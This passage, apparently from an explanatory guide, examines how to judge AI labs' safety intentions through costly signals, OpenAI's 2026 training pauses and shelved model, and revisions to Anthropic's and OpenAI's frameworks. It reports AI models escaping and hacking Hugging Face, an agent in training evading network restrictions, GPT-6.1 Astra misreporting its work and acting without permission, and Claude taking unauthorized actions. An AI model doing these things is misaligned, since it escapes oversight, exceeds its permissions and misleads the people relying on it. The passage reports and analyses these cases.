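Nobody knows the real percentages. The calculation is useful mainly because it makes the observer consider how often an insincere lab would have done the same thing, which is easy to forget when a lab does something impressive. It also helps the observer avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the same threat of legislation led a lab to pause in two successive months, the second pause adds little evidence about the lab's intentions.

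### Four ways a signal can be costly

Quek sorts costly signals into four types, based on when the sender incurs the cost and whether the sender's later conduct changes it. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied these types to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a CSET report from October 2023. The AI examples below come from that report.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | AI example |
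|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays for backing down | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification, or accounting for the AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start | Yes, following through recovers some of the cost | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

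One act often combines several types of cost. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an allied country, where construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost. A lab that builds a secure testing centre and then staffs it incurs similar costs. But a sender can often stop paying installments, so an announcement of permanent monitoring is weaker evidence than a building that already exists, unless someone outside the lab can check that the monitoring continues.

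CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions that will make the sender lose something "if they back down". This fits tied hands well but not sunk costs, which the sender has lost whatever happens next. One of CSET's examples of a sunk cost, licensing and registration requirements for algorithms, works better for governments than for labs. Creating a licensing system shows that a government takes the matter seriously, but a lab must buy a compulsory licence to stay in business, so buying one isn't evidence of any other intention.

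In Quek's experiments, all four types of signal made a sender more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when the cost was low. These results may not apply to companies, because the experiments drew on international politics. The experiments also measured what convinces people, and a signal can convince people without being good evidence.

### The dispute over the CSET report

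The full CSET report compared how OpenAI and Anthropic had released their early models. OpenAI published a long system card with GPT-4 in March 2023. The report recognized the costs behind the card, including about eight months of safety work before release and the embarrassment of listing the model's faults. But it judged the card less successful as a signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the company had released ChatGPT four months earlier and set off a rush among its competitors. Anthropic had kept its model, Claude, off the market until other companies offered comparable products, which the report treated as a costly signal of restraint.

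The comparison is reasonable but less clear-cut than it looks. Anthropic probably gave up revenue and publicity by waiting, but it was a young company with little experience of selling to the public, so an outsider can't tell how much of the delay came from caution. OpenAI also delayed, by eight months, and with a more capable model. The contrast with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had not expected to become so popular, was the main thing that counted against the company.

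Toner sat on OpenAI's board when the paper came out. According to The New York Times, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to colleagues that he had reprimanded Toner over the paper, which he considered dangerous to the company while a federal regulator was investigating OpenAI. Toner defended it as academic work. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Its statement did not mention the paper. Within days Altman was back and Toner had left the board. The paper was evidently a source of conflict, but the public record doesn't show how much it contributed to the dismissal.

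The episode is itself a case of costly signalling. Criticism of a company by one of its own directors carries more weight than the same criticism from a stranger, because the director has more to lose. Altman complained on roughly those grounds. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Toner has since praised OpenAI as well, calling its decision to pause some of its work in August 2026 a positive sign.

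### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

In July, OpenAI's models escaped and hacked Hugging Face. On 7 August, OpenAI said that it was slowing the release of a different model, Astra. It could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack skills in the Preparedness Framework, its safety framework. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that, after the July incident, the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for successful outputs. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

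OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total. It estimated that monitoring would take roughly 20% of the inference compute it covered (the computing power used to run the models). This is an installment cost, which OpenAI will keep incurring only as long as it keeps the monitoring. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) reports an outside estimate of $4 million to $15 million for the computing used to investigate the hack. That is a separate expense, and it is little help in estimating what the pause cost.

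OpenAI's clearest loss was time, and it didn't lose very much. Work on customer products continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the restart of the largest run to 28 August, ten days after the company announced that the run was on hold. Astra had launched by 11 September, five weeks after the first warning. A few weeks can matter when competitors are releasing models every month, but a lab could accept such a delay even if it were unwilling to give up its place at the front.

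Altman's explanation was that OpenAI had always said it would act if its models' capabilities outran its work on safety. This has some merit. OpenAI had committed in advance, in its Preparedness Framework, to pausing development at the Critical level. It could have avoided the consequences by waiting for firmer evidence about Astra, but it acted on evidence that it described as preliminary. Companies don't always keep such promises, and in February Anthropic had rolled back its own pledge to pause. However, OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the time, and a commitment binds less if the company can revise it soon after it becomes inconvenient.

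OpenAI was less consistent about the role of the hack. According to Forlini, it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But in its announcement, OpenAI named the hack as one of two developments behind the change and said it had stopped some work immediately afterwards. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI had already planned stronger safeguards and the hack made them urgent.

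Other motives could have produced the same pause. OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems, which created legal exposure whatever OpenAI thought about catastrophic risk. A second incident that summer would have been much harder to defend. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but it may not have compelled this pause, because OpenAI has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May to match Californian and European law. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires.

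Political pressure was growing too. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, notes that lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill. The technology site TechSpot wondered how far a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders had influenced OpenAI. The Sanders post it reproduced dates from 10 August, three days after OpenAI first announced a slowdown, so the post could have affected the second announcement but not the first.

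Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, called the pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. He also told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without it. The head of safety systems and several other senior staff had recently left. Wanting to keep staff is partly self-interested, but it differs from fearing a lawsuit. If a company needs employees who insist on caution, their views help determine what it will do next, so an observer can reasonably count those views as part of the company's intentions.

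An insincere lab had so many reasons to pause in August 2026 that the worked example's invented 10% chance of it doing so looks too low. At 40%, the pause would raise the probability of sincerity from 50% to 60%. The pause is still useful evidence, and it supports the fairly specific conclusion that OpenAI was willing to accept a delay of several weeks when it suspected that a model had crossed the company's own danger threshold.

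### The second pause and the shelved model

On 20 September an AI agent in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had again paused training of its most advanced models. It said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that the company also abandoned the affected training run and planned to start a new one. Abandoning a run wastes the computing power already used on it. ChatGPT and the public programming interface were unaffected.

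Three days later OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account of the reasons. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was worse than its predecessor because it was not always honest with users about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. But it was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

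When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up a stronger product and whatever it had spent on developing it. It also had to explain the decision one day before its annual developer conference. But customers already had other new models. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, points out that GPT-6 Astra had come out earlier that month and that GPT-6 Sol and Luna had followed the week before. OpenAI also expected its future models to be more capable than the cancelled one, so it was giving up an early upgrade and could hope to recover most of the lost sales.

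Product quality is the most convincing alternative explanation. An agent that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and a company with no interest in wider safety might well refuse to sell it. A model that customers liked but that endangered other people would be a better test of motives. Astra came closer to this in August, because security teams would pay for its hacking skills while much of the danger fell on outsiders. The August delay is therefore probably better evidence than the shelved model that OpenAI is concerned for people who aren't its customers.

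A shortage of computing power may have made the September pause less of a sacrifice for OpenAI. Two weeks earlier, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that heavy use of Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. If the company could move chips from training to paying customers, a pause would have caused delay but also brought in revenue. This explanation fits August less well because Astra had not yet launched.

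OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* describes them as trying to persuade investors that their businesses were growing fast and governments that their models were safe. A pause helps with governments and may reassure investors who fear a scandal, but it also suggests slower growth, so it is hard to say whether the coming share sale made a pause more or less attractive. OpenAI was at an earlier stage than Anthropic, so its reputation probably mattered more as a long-term asset than as a way to raise the price of shares that autumn.

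In an essay on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that they named no outside verifier. A company that wants credit for restraint has a reason to emphasise what the restraint cost, though the cost may well have been real. Outsiders could not check without knowing what OpenAI had planned to do in those weeks.

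### How signals can be faked or misread

Rosenstock recommends asking how hard it would be to send a signal without doing the thing it stands for. An actual pause is expensive, but announcing one takes only a blog post, and outsiders can't see which training runs have stopped. Faking a complete pause would be risky because hundreds of employees would know. A lab could more easily pause work it was about to stop anyway, or leave the dates vague. In August, OpenAI did not say when its slowdown had begun, so readers could not work out how long it had lasted.

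A lab sometimes makes a sacrifice without publicizing it. Anthropic stopped using its riskier reinforcement-learning environments on unreleased models for several weeks after three incidents that it had disclosed in July. It revealed the pause only on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In mid-August Anthropic had argued publicly that its safeguards, if it followed them, made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Anyone comparing Anthropic with OpenAI that month would have thought that only OpenAI had held back training. Because Anthropic didn't announce its pause at the time, publicity is a less likely motive for it. The evidence would be stronger if someone outside the company had confirmed the dates.

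A public decision to hold back a model can have more than one audience. In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public because of its hacking abilities. *The Deferral Trap* reports that selected technology partners received access so that defenders could prepare. Limiting access restricted sales, but it also advertised the model's power to large companies worried about their own security. A cautious lab and a lab seeking attention could have made the same choice. Rosenstock adds that a signal may differ from what its sender intended, so a misleading signal does not prove bad faith.

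Observers can also misjudge the size of a cost. CSET cautions that companies may think about costs differently from governments. A three-week delay may reasonably seem trivial to a legislator and a serious sacrifice to engineers who expect a competitor to launch in two weeks.

A proposal from OpenAI shows how a lab could keep the exact terms of a promise and still defeat its purpose. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that labs agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next fragment of text (lower is better). Labs would not train past a limit until they had better ways to monitor their models. This would constrain the labs if they all measured perplexity the same way, but they don't. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic divides text into more fragments per word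 than OpenAI does. This lowers its perplexity per fragment, so its models would look closer to any fixed limit than they were.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, pointed out that labs take these measurements after the first stage of training, so a lab could stay within the limit and put more effort into reinforcement learning. OpenAI's earlier models GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same prediction score, but The Rupture Brief reports that they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. A lab that used this loophole would be keeping its word while its models became more powerful. Pachocki proposed using other measurements alongside perplexity, which could close the loophole if the labs agreed on them.

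### Filings and blog posts

A false statement of fact is riskier for a lab in a securities filing than in a blog post, because investors can sue over material falsehoods in the filing, while SB 53's penalties for false safety claims are modest. A lab therefore has a strong reason to be accurate when its filing describes its revenue or the powers of its board.

The advantage is much less clear for statements of intention. Suppose a lab writes in its filing that it intends to pause whenever its safeguards fall behind. If it later carries on, it can reply that it meant what it said but circumstances changed, and it will almost certainly have warned in the same filing that plans may change. An investor would have to show that the original statement was untrue or misleading. Outsiders can test a lab's conduct better against a blog post that commits it to pausing at a defined threshold than against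 a filing that only describes its hopes.

A warning gains little value as evidence from appearing in a filing. If 99% of labs that fear losing control of their models would mention the danger in a prospectus, and so would 99% of labs that don't, an observer can't use the warning to tell which labs have that fear. Comparing a lab's filing with its blog is more useful. If the filing describes a safeguard more weakly than the blog does, the lawyers may have been unable to support the stronger version, or they may have thought that investors wouldn't care. The difference is therefore a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that the blog exaggerated.

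Blog posts also vary greatly as evidence of intention. OpenAI's statement that it restarted its largest run on 28 August gives a date that many of its employees could contradict. On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the company also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. But the document describes complete safety cases, meaning full evidence-based arguments about risk, as "an aspirational north star", so OpenAI would break no promise by training its next model without one.

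## How researchers track changes in safety commitments

Labs often revise their safety frameworks. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, between February and July 2026. By carefully comparing versions, outside observers can establish which promises a lab has dropped, loosened or added, but they usually need other evidence to explain the changes.

### Comparing versions

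Researchers first save a dated copy of every version, because a lab can edit or remove a web page without telling anyone. ConductAtlas (2026), a commercial service that tracks companies' policies, stores each copy with its capture time and a hash, which is a code calculated from the text that changes if the text is edited. On 6 July 2026 it logged an update to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* in which the only changes were a missing title line and a stray "Loading...". ConductAtlas rated the update as minor, but a simple count of updates would have included it.

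Researchers then match clauses that deal with the same subject, even if the lab has moved or renamed them. They can classify each difference as an addition, a deletion, a new condition, a new threshold or a change in who decides. These labels don't show whether a promise became weaker. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic reduced what it was promising by adding words to a footnote in its policy. Its security standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders.

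Labs' own change logs save researchers time, but the labs choose what to include. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces the history of a clause about competitors. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic's log for that version lists eleven changes as the most notable, including a longer interval between tests, but omits this one.

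On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) provides marked-up comparisons for several small revisions but not for the February 2026 rewrite. The entry for that rewrite is two sentences long and links to a blog post. This isn't necessarily evasive, since a marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would have been hard to read, but outsiders have to match the old and new clauses themselves.

Web archives help when a lab keeps no log of changes or leaves something out of it. They capture pages at irregular intervals, so they may show only that a change happened between two dates. Tax filings take longer to appear but follow a more regular schedule. American nonprofits describe their mission every year on a public tax return, Form 990, and later edits to a website can't alter a return already filed.

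### Anthropic's policy before and after February 2026

The table compares the main clauses of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, with those of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0.

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main promise | Not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe without adequate safeguards | To maintain certain safeguards whatever rivals do, and to recommend stronger ones to the whole industry | Deletion |
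| Pausing | Pause training if required security is not in place | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors | New condition |
| AI that automates AI research | First trigger is a model that can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Trigger is a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | New threshold |
| Security against theft by states | Required if AI dramatically accelerates AI progress | Recommended to the industry | Deletion |
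| Accepting more risk because rivals do | Board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Board and Trust must both approve | Who decides |
| Reporting | Summaries when Anthropic deploys a model | A Risk Report every three to six months and a public list of safety goals | Addition |

The pause in version 2.2 was the last of several steps. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was well below a danger threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it and apply stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3. If those weren't ready, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If these also failed, it had to withdraw the model or, where the risk was theft, delete its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Meanwhile, it could not train an equally capable model until the security part of ASL-3 was in place. Training could then continue even if the protections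 against misuse were unfinished, so the pause was narrower than many summaries suggest.

Version 3.0 commits Anthropic to delay in two cases. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. That delay lasts until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments and Anthropic's own precautions fall short of theirs. One careless competitor at the frontier is enough to remove both obligations, so Anthropic has not promised to pause in a close race with uneven safety standards, when pausing would be hardest.

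The timing of the new research threshold looks suspicious. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite removed the old entry-level threshold, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk from models with misaligned goals to an acceptable level. However, Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so the change saved it less work than the timing suggests.

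Later revisions strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In July, in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promised fully unredacted reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. It also promised to disclose when it redacts the public version. Anthropic had clarified in April that it might pause in situations its commitments don't cover, and in the July text it writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases. This states an intention, but nobody could show that Anthropic had failed to give a pause strong consideration.

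### Anthropic's reasons and the response

Anthropic (2026) explained that parts of its original plan had not worked. It had expected the danger thresholds to be clear enough to persuade governments and other companies to act. But its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, and those tests couldn't show that the risk was high. Longer studies finished only after more powerful models had arrived. American politics had also turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, which RAND, a research institute, had concluded about security against the most capable state attackers.

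The main justification in the policy itself is a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one careful lab stops while others continue, the least careful labs set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research. Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has elaborated on these arguments. Williams and Freund describe one justification as being that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

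Williams and Freund at first disliked the revision but came to view it more favourably. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their promises without adding anything in return. They also argue that a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and that a report in which the company admits to high risk and justifies going ahead would attract less attention. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and they note that it lowered none of its existing safeguards. They prefer an open change to a promise that Anthropic would have escaped by arguing that it contributed little to the risk.

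Their approval depends heavily on the new Risk Reports, which cover some models used only inside the company and explain why Anthropic decided to proceed. Anthropic still writes these reports and grades its own progress. The policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and has redactions that prevent readers from judging its conclusions.

Mowshowitz is harsher. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that the revision broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. His criticism is compatible with much of what Williams and Freund say. The new policy may be more honest than the old one and still have let down an engineer who took a job at Anthropic because of the pledge to pause.

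### The word "safely" in OpenAI's mission

In February 2026 Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, pointed out a change in OpenAI's tax return for 2024. OpenAI's mission statement from 2023 described AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI's *Form 990* (2025), which Altman signed on 17 November 2025, gives the mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Fortune (2026) reported that every earlier return had included "safely". This claim is broader than Ebrahim's, so researchers should check the older returns before repeating it.

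The return doesn't show exactly when OpenAI made the change. OpenAI had already used the shorter sentence in April 2025, at the start of its *Preparedness Framework*, and followed it with a sentence saying that "we are committed to safely developing and deploying" highly capable AI. It repeated both sentences almost word for word in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026. So OpenAI removed "safely" from the mission statement but continued to state, in the next sentence, that it was committed to developing and deploying AI safely.

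The deletion is weak evidence that OpenAI cares less about safety, because the old wording specified no conduct that anyone could have checked. The loss of the phrase about financial return is more informative. Ebrahim connects the new wording with OpenAI's move from a nonprofit to a business increasingly focused on profit, and Fortune reports that OpenAI was giving up almost three-quarters of nonprofit control to investors and employees. A company with so many outside owners could hardly call itself unconstrained by financial return, so dropping the phrase made the mission statement more accurate. But the change in ownership also gave OpenAI stronger reasons to put revenue first.

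### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which replaced one from December 2023, lets OpenAI reduce the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and support that claim with information.

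Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause. OpenAI's change log lists it under "Clarify our focus on marginal risk". This heading understates the change, because permission to lower safeguards adds a new condition to OpenAI's promise to have them. But OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement published the same day, describes the clause and its conditions plainly.

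The argument for the clause is that a safeguard achieves little if dangerous users can switch to a rival model without one. But many small increases in risk can add up. In a hypothetical case, an unprotected model creates a 5% chance of disaster each year, and another lab would add 0.2 percentage points by relaxing its own safeguards. That lab could reasonably call its contribution small, but ten labs reasoning the same way would together add about two percentage points.

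The requirement to stay above the rival's level may also be easy to meet, because almost any protection is stronger than none. Most of the restraint therefore comes from OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk. Its Safety Advisory Group recommends a course of action, the chief executive or a person he designates decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The duty to announce any reduction is the most useful part for outsiders, because OpenAI would clearly break the framework if it lowered its safeguards on these grounds without an announcement. By contrast, Anthropic's promises to delay depend on its private assessment of its lead and of its competitors' precautions.

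The same revision removed persuasion from the risks that OpenAI tracks. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, and cited a response from OpenAI's own model o3 that described the company's argument as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing", though a chatbot's opinion is weak evidence here. A better check is to compare the old framework with the documents that now cover persuasion. The old framework defined a "Critical" level of persuasive ability, and a ban on using ChatGPT for political campaigns does not replace a threshold for the model itself.

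### From a weaker text to a weaker intention

A lab that promises less has not necessarily come to care less about safety. Anthropic paused some of its training for several weeks in the summer of 2026, after it had dropped its general promise to pause. Weaker wording is also common, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that scores AI companies, has found that pledges weakened. Competition probably pushes labs to soften demanding promises whether or not their aims have changed. In an invented example, 70% of labs whose aims had changed would soften such a promise, as would 50% of labs whose aims had not. An observer who initially saw a 50% chance that a lab's aims had changed should raise that estimate to only 58% after seeing a softer text.

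A lab whose aims have changed should be willing to drop promises that are easy to keep as well as difficult ones, and to cut safeguards it already has. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections and gave the Trust more power, which is evidence against a change in aims. Two other facts are evidence for one. As Williams and Freund observe, Anthropic could easily have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval for its most capable models. It also loosened rules close to the time they would have applied. It excluded more insiders from its security standard in May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, and it removed the entry-level research threshold as its models approached it. However, companies often discover problems with a rule when they have to apply it, so the timing alone doesn't show that Anthropic's aims changed.

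If a lab's aim is the same and only its circumstances have changed, it should be able to say what changed. Anthropic can fairly point to the political climate. Its argument about competitors is weaker, because it already had competitors in 2023, and it concedes that the situation it fears, where one lab pauses while others race ahead, "has not yet arisen". A lab in this position should campaign for rules that bind everyone and restore its promises if those rules arrive. Williams and Freund think Anthropic has done less for regulation than its own argument implies it should. If Congress passed strong rules and Anthropic still declined to promise a pause, changed circumstances would look like a much less plausible explanation.

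The third possibility is that the promise was never workable, and this is the one Anthropic's own history best supports. In 2023 it recognised that it would probably struggle to implement some later safeguards alone. It left them largely undefined and hoped that governments would help by the time it needed them. Without that help, a promise to have the safeguards or stop would eventually have become a promise to stop. A company can always stop, but Anthropic thought it couldn't do so and remain at the frontier, so this defence will persuade only those who agree that it should stay there.

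An unworkable promise can be an honest mistake or a misleading one, depending on what the people who made it believed. Board papers from 2023, or messages to recruits about the likelihood of a pause, would help show which it was. If Anthropic's leaders expected never to pause when they made the promise, they misled people even though their aims never changed. The public documents don't establish that, but they do suggest that Anthropic relied too heavily on governments acting, which explains the revision at least as well as a loss of concern about safety does.

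### Whether a revisable promise is a commitment

A safety framework that a lab can revise can still count as a commitment, because observers can check the lab's conduct against the current version. But it gives them little assurance about what the lab will do in the future, and in that respect it is closer to an announced policy than to a promise. Ordinarily, the person who receives a promise can release the person who made it, but a lab that can revise its own framework can release itself.

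The labs gave some warning that their commitments could change. OpenAI called its framework "a living document" in the December 2023 version, and Anthropic says it always intended its own to be one. But Williams and Freund think Anthropic gave the impression that its pledge to pause was binding and failed to correct it. A company that benefits from such an impression is partly responsible for it, even if a footnote contains an exception.

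A revisable promise constrains a lab more when revising it is difficult or has consequences. After Anthropic revised its commitments in February 2026, some people stopped trusting them. Anthropic's procedure also makes revision slightly harder, because the board must approve changes after consulting the Trust, though the Trust cannot veto them. Version 3.0 slightly loosened the notice requirement by letting Anthropic publish changes on the day they take effect, whereas version 2.2 required it to update the public text beforehand.

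California's SB 53 requires large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, but it may have little effect on the promises discussed here. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the statute does not define a "material modification". Both labs have also written separate documents to comply with the law. OpenAI promises to publish its justification for material updates to the *Frontier Governance Framework* within 30 days, but its *Preparedness Framework* sets no such deadline. If the legal duty covers only the compliance documents, a lab could rewrite its more ambitious voluntary promises without justifying the change.

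A longer notice period would make a revisable promise more useful. If Anthropic had promised to give 90 days' notice of any loosening, the old threshold for AI research would have stayed in force until late May 2026. Employees and outside researchers would have had three months to object, and any model that crossed the threshold in that time would still have triggered the old requirements.

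## How researchers compare promises with conduct

Comparing versions of a policy shows what a lab currently promises. To find out whether the lab keeps those promises, researchers need a rubric, a list of criteria with rules for awarding points. A rubric lets them score many companies the same way, but the scores depend heavily on how they interpret vague wording and what they do when a company has published nothing.

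### Turning eight promises into 30 questions

Sixteen companies signed the voluntary commitments to the White House, seven in July 2023, eight that September and Apple in July 2024. The eight commitments are loosely worded. In the seventh, for example, companies "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, advancing safety research, protecting children and advancing privacy, a goal so broad that a company could point to almost anything as progress.

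*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by four researchers from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, splits one sentence of the commitments into four yes-or-no questions, one for each phrase, and defines what counts as a yes. A company earned the point for empowering its trust and safety team if its documents identified such a team and indicated that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and the chatbot company Inflection earned that point.

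The eight commitments are scored with 30 one-point questions, so commitments with more questions count for more. Public reporting has seven questions, or 23% of the total, while third-party reporting (rewarding outsiders who find flaws) has two, or 7%. The White House had set no such priorities. If each commitment counted equally, the average score would fall from 53% to 49%, and Microsoft would overtake Google for third place.

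The researchers accepted only evidence that the companies had deliberately published by 31 December 2024. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses. After reading each company's main documents, they used the AI search service Perplexity to look for more evidence on every question and reviewed the documents it found. For questions about a particular model, they used the company's flagship.

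Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest. The researchers call this agreement substantial, but when about half the answers are yes, two people guessing at random would agree about 50% of the time. The scorers therefore got only roughly halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments. They published every score with its justification, so anyone who disagrees can rescore the companies.

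### What the companies scored

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3%. Anthropic scored 80.0%, Google 76.7% and Microsoft 73.3%, while Apple came last with 13.3%. The average score was 53%. Companies did worst on securing their model weights against theft, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The paper is inconsistent about that last result. Its tables give Palantir, a data-analysis company, full marks on model weights, which would raise the average from 17% to 23% and leave ten companies with zero. But the text lists Palantir among the companies that scored zero and says no company got full marks, so the researchers probably intended 17%.

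The highest average, 92%, was for watermarking and related ways of marking AI-generated content. Half the companies made no audio or image models and automatically received all four of the category's points. Those points are worth 13.3% of the total, as much as Apple earned altogether. A company with 11 points, including these four, scores 37%. If the researchers had left out questions that didn't apply, it would have scored 7 out of 26, or 27%.

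The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company also acted against it. Meta's partnership with two child-protection organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A point therefore shows that a company documented a relevant action, which may be much less than keeping the promise.

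### Whether silence should count against a company

A company scored zero on a question if the researchers found no relevant documents or if the documents contained too little evidence. As a simplified example, suppose that the eight promises count equally toward the total, that companies never lie in their documents, and that they don't mention promises they have broken.

| Company | Promises kept | Promises documented | Score if silence counts as failure | Score if silence is left out |
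|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | 62.5% | 100% |
| B | 5 | 5 | 62.5% | 100% |
| C | 5 | 3 | 37.5% | 100% |

The score measures disclosed conduct. Company A kept every promise and Company B broke three, but they get the same score. Company C behaved as well as B but scores lower because it published less. Leaving out promises a company publishes nothing about would be worse, since a company could then get a perfect score by publishing only good news. An outsider can tell only that A and B each kept between 62.5% and 100% of their promises. By the same reasoning, the companies' true average on securing model weights could be anything from 17% to 100%.

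The researchers acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. They still defend counting silence as zero because the companies made these promises publicly, had spoken in favour of transparency, and were supposed to be earning the public's trust. They also argue that the rule is fair because each company controls its own score by deciding what to publish. They accept that a company may have good reasons to keep security details private. But each of the three points on model weights went to at least one company, so the others could probably reveal more without weakening their defences.

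This is a good argument for publishing the scores and pressing companies to explain themselves, but it doesn't make silence proof of a broken promise. Silence is stronger evidence when it would have been easy to speak. A company that pays outsiders to report flaws in its AI models will want to publicise the reward, because a secret one attracts no reports. The eight zeros on third-party reporting are therefore fairly strong evidence that those companies had no programme that clearly covered AI. Salesforce had a programme but did not specify that it included its AI systems. The zeros on model weights are weaker evidence, because a company with good security might also say little about it.

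The White House study gives a zero both for documented failures and for missing information. A rubric could reduce this problem by scoring the two separately. Where information is missing, finding out whether a lab kept its promise would still require access to private records, like the access the evaluation group METR had when it reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports.

### The AI Safety Index

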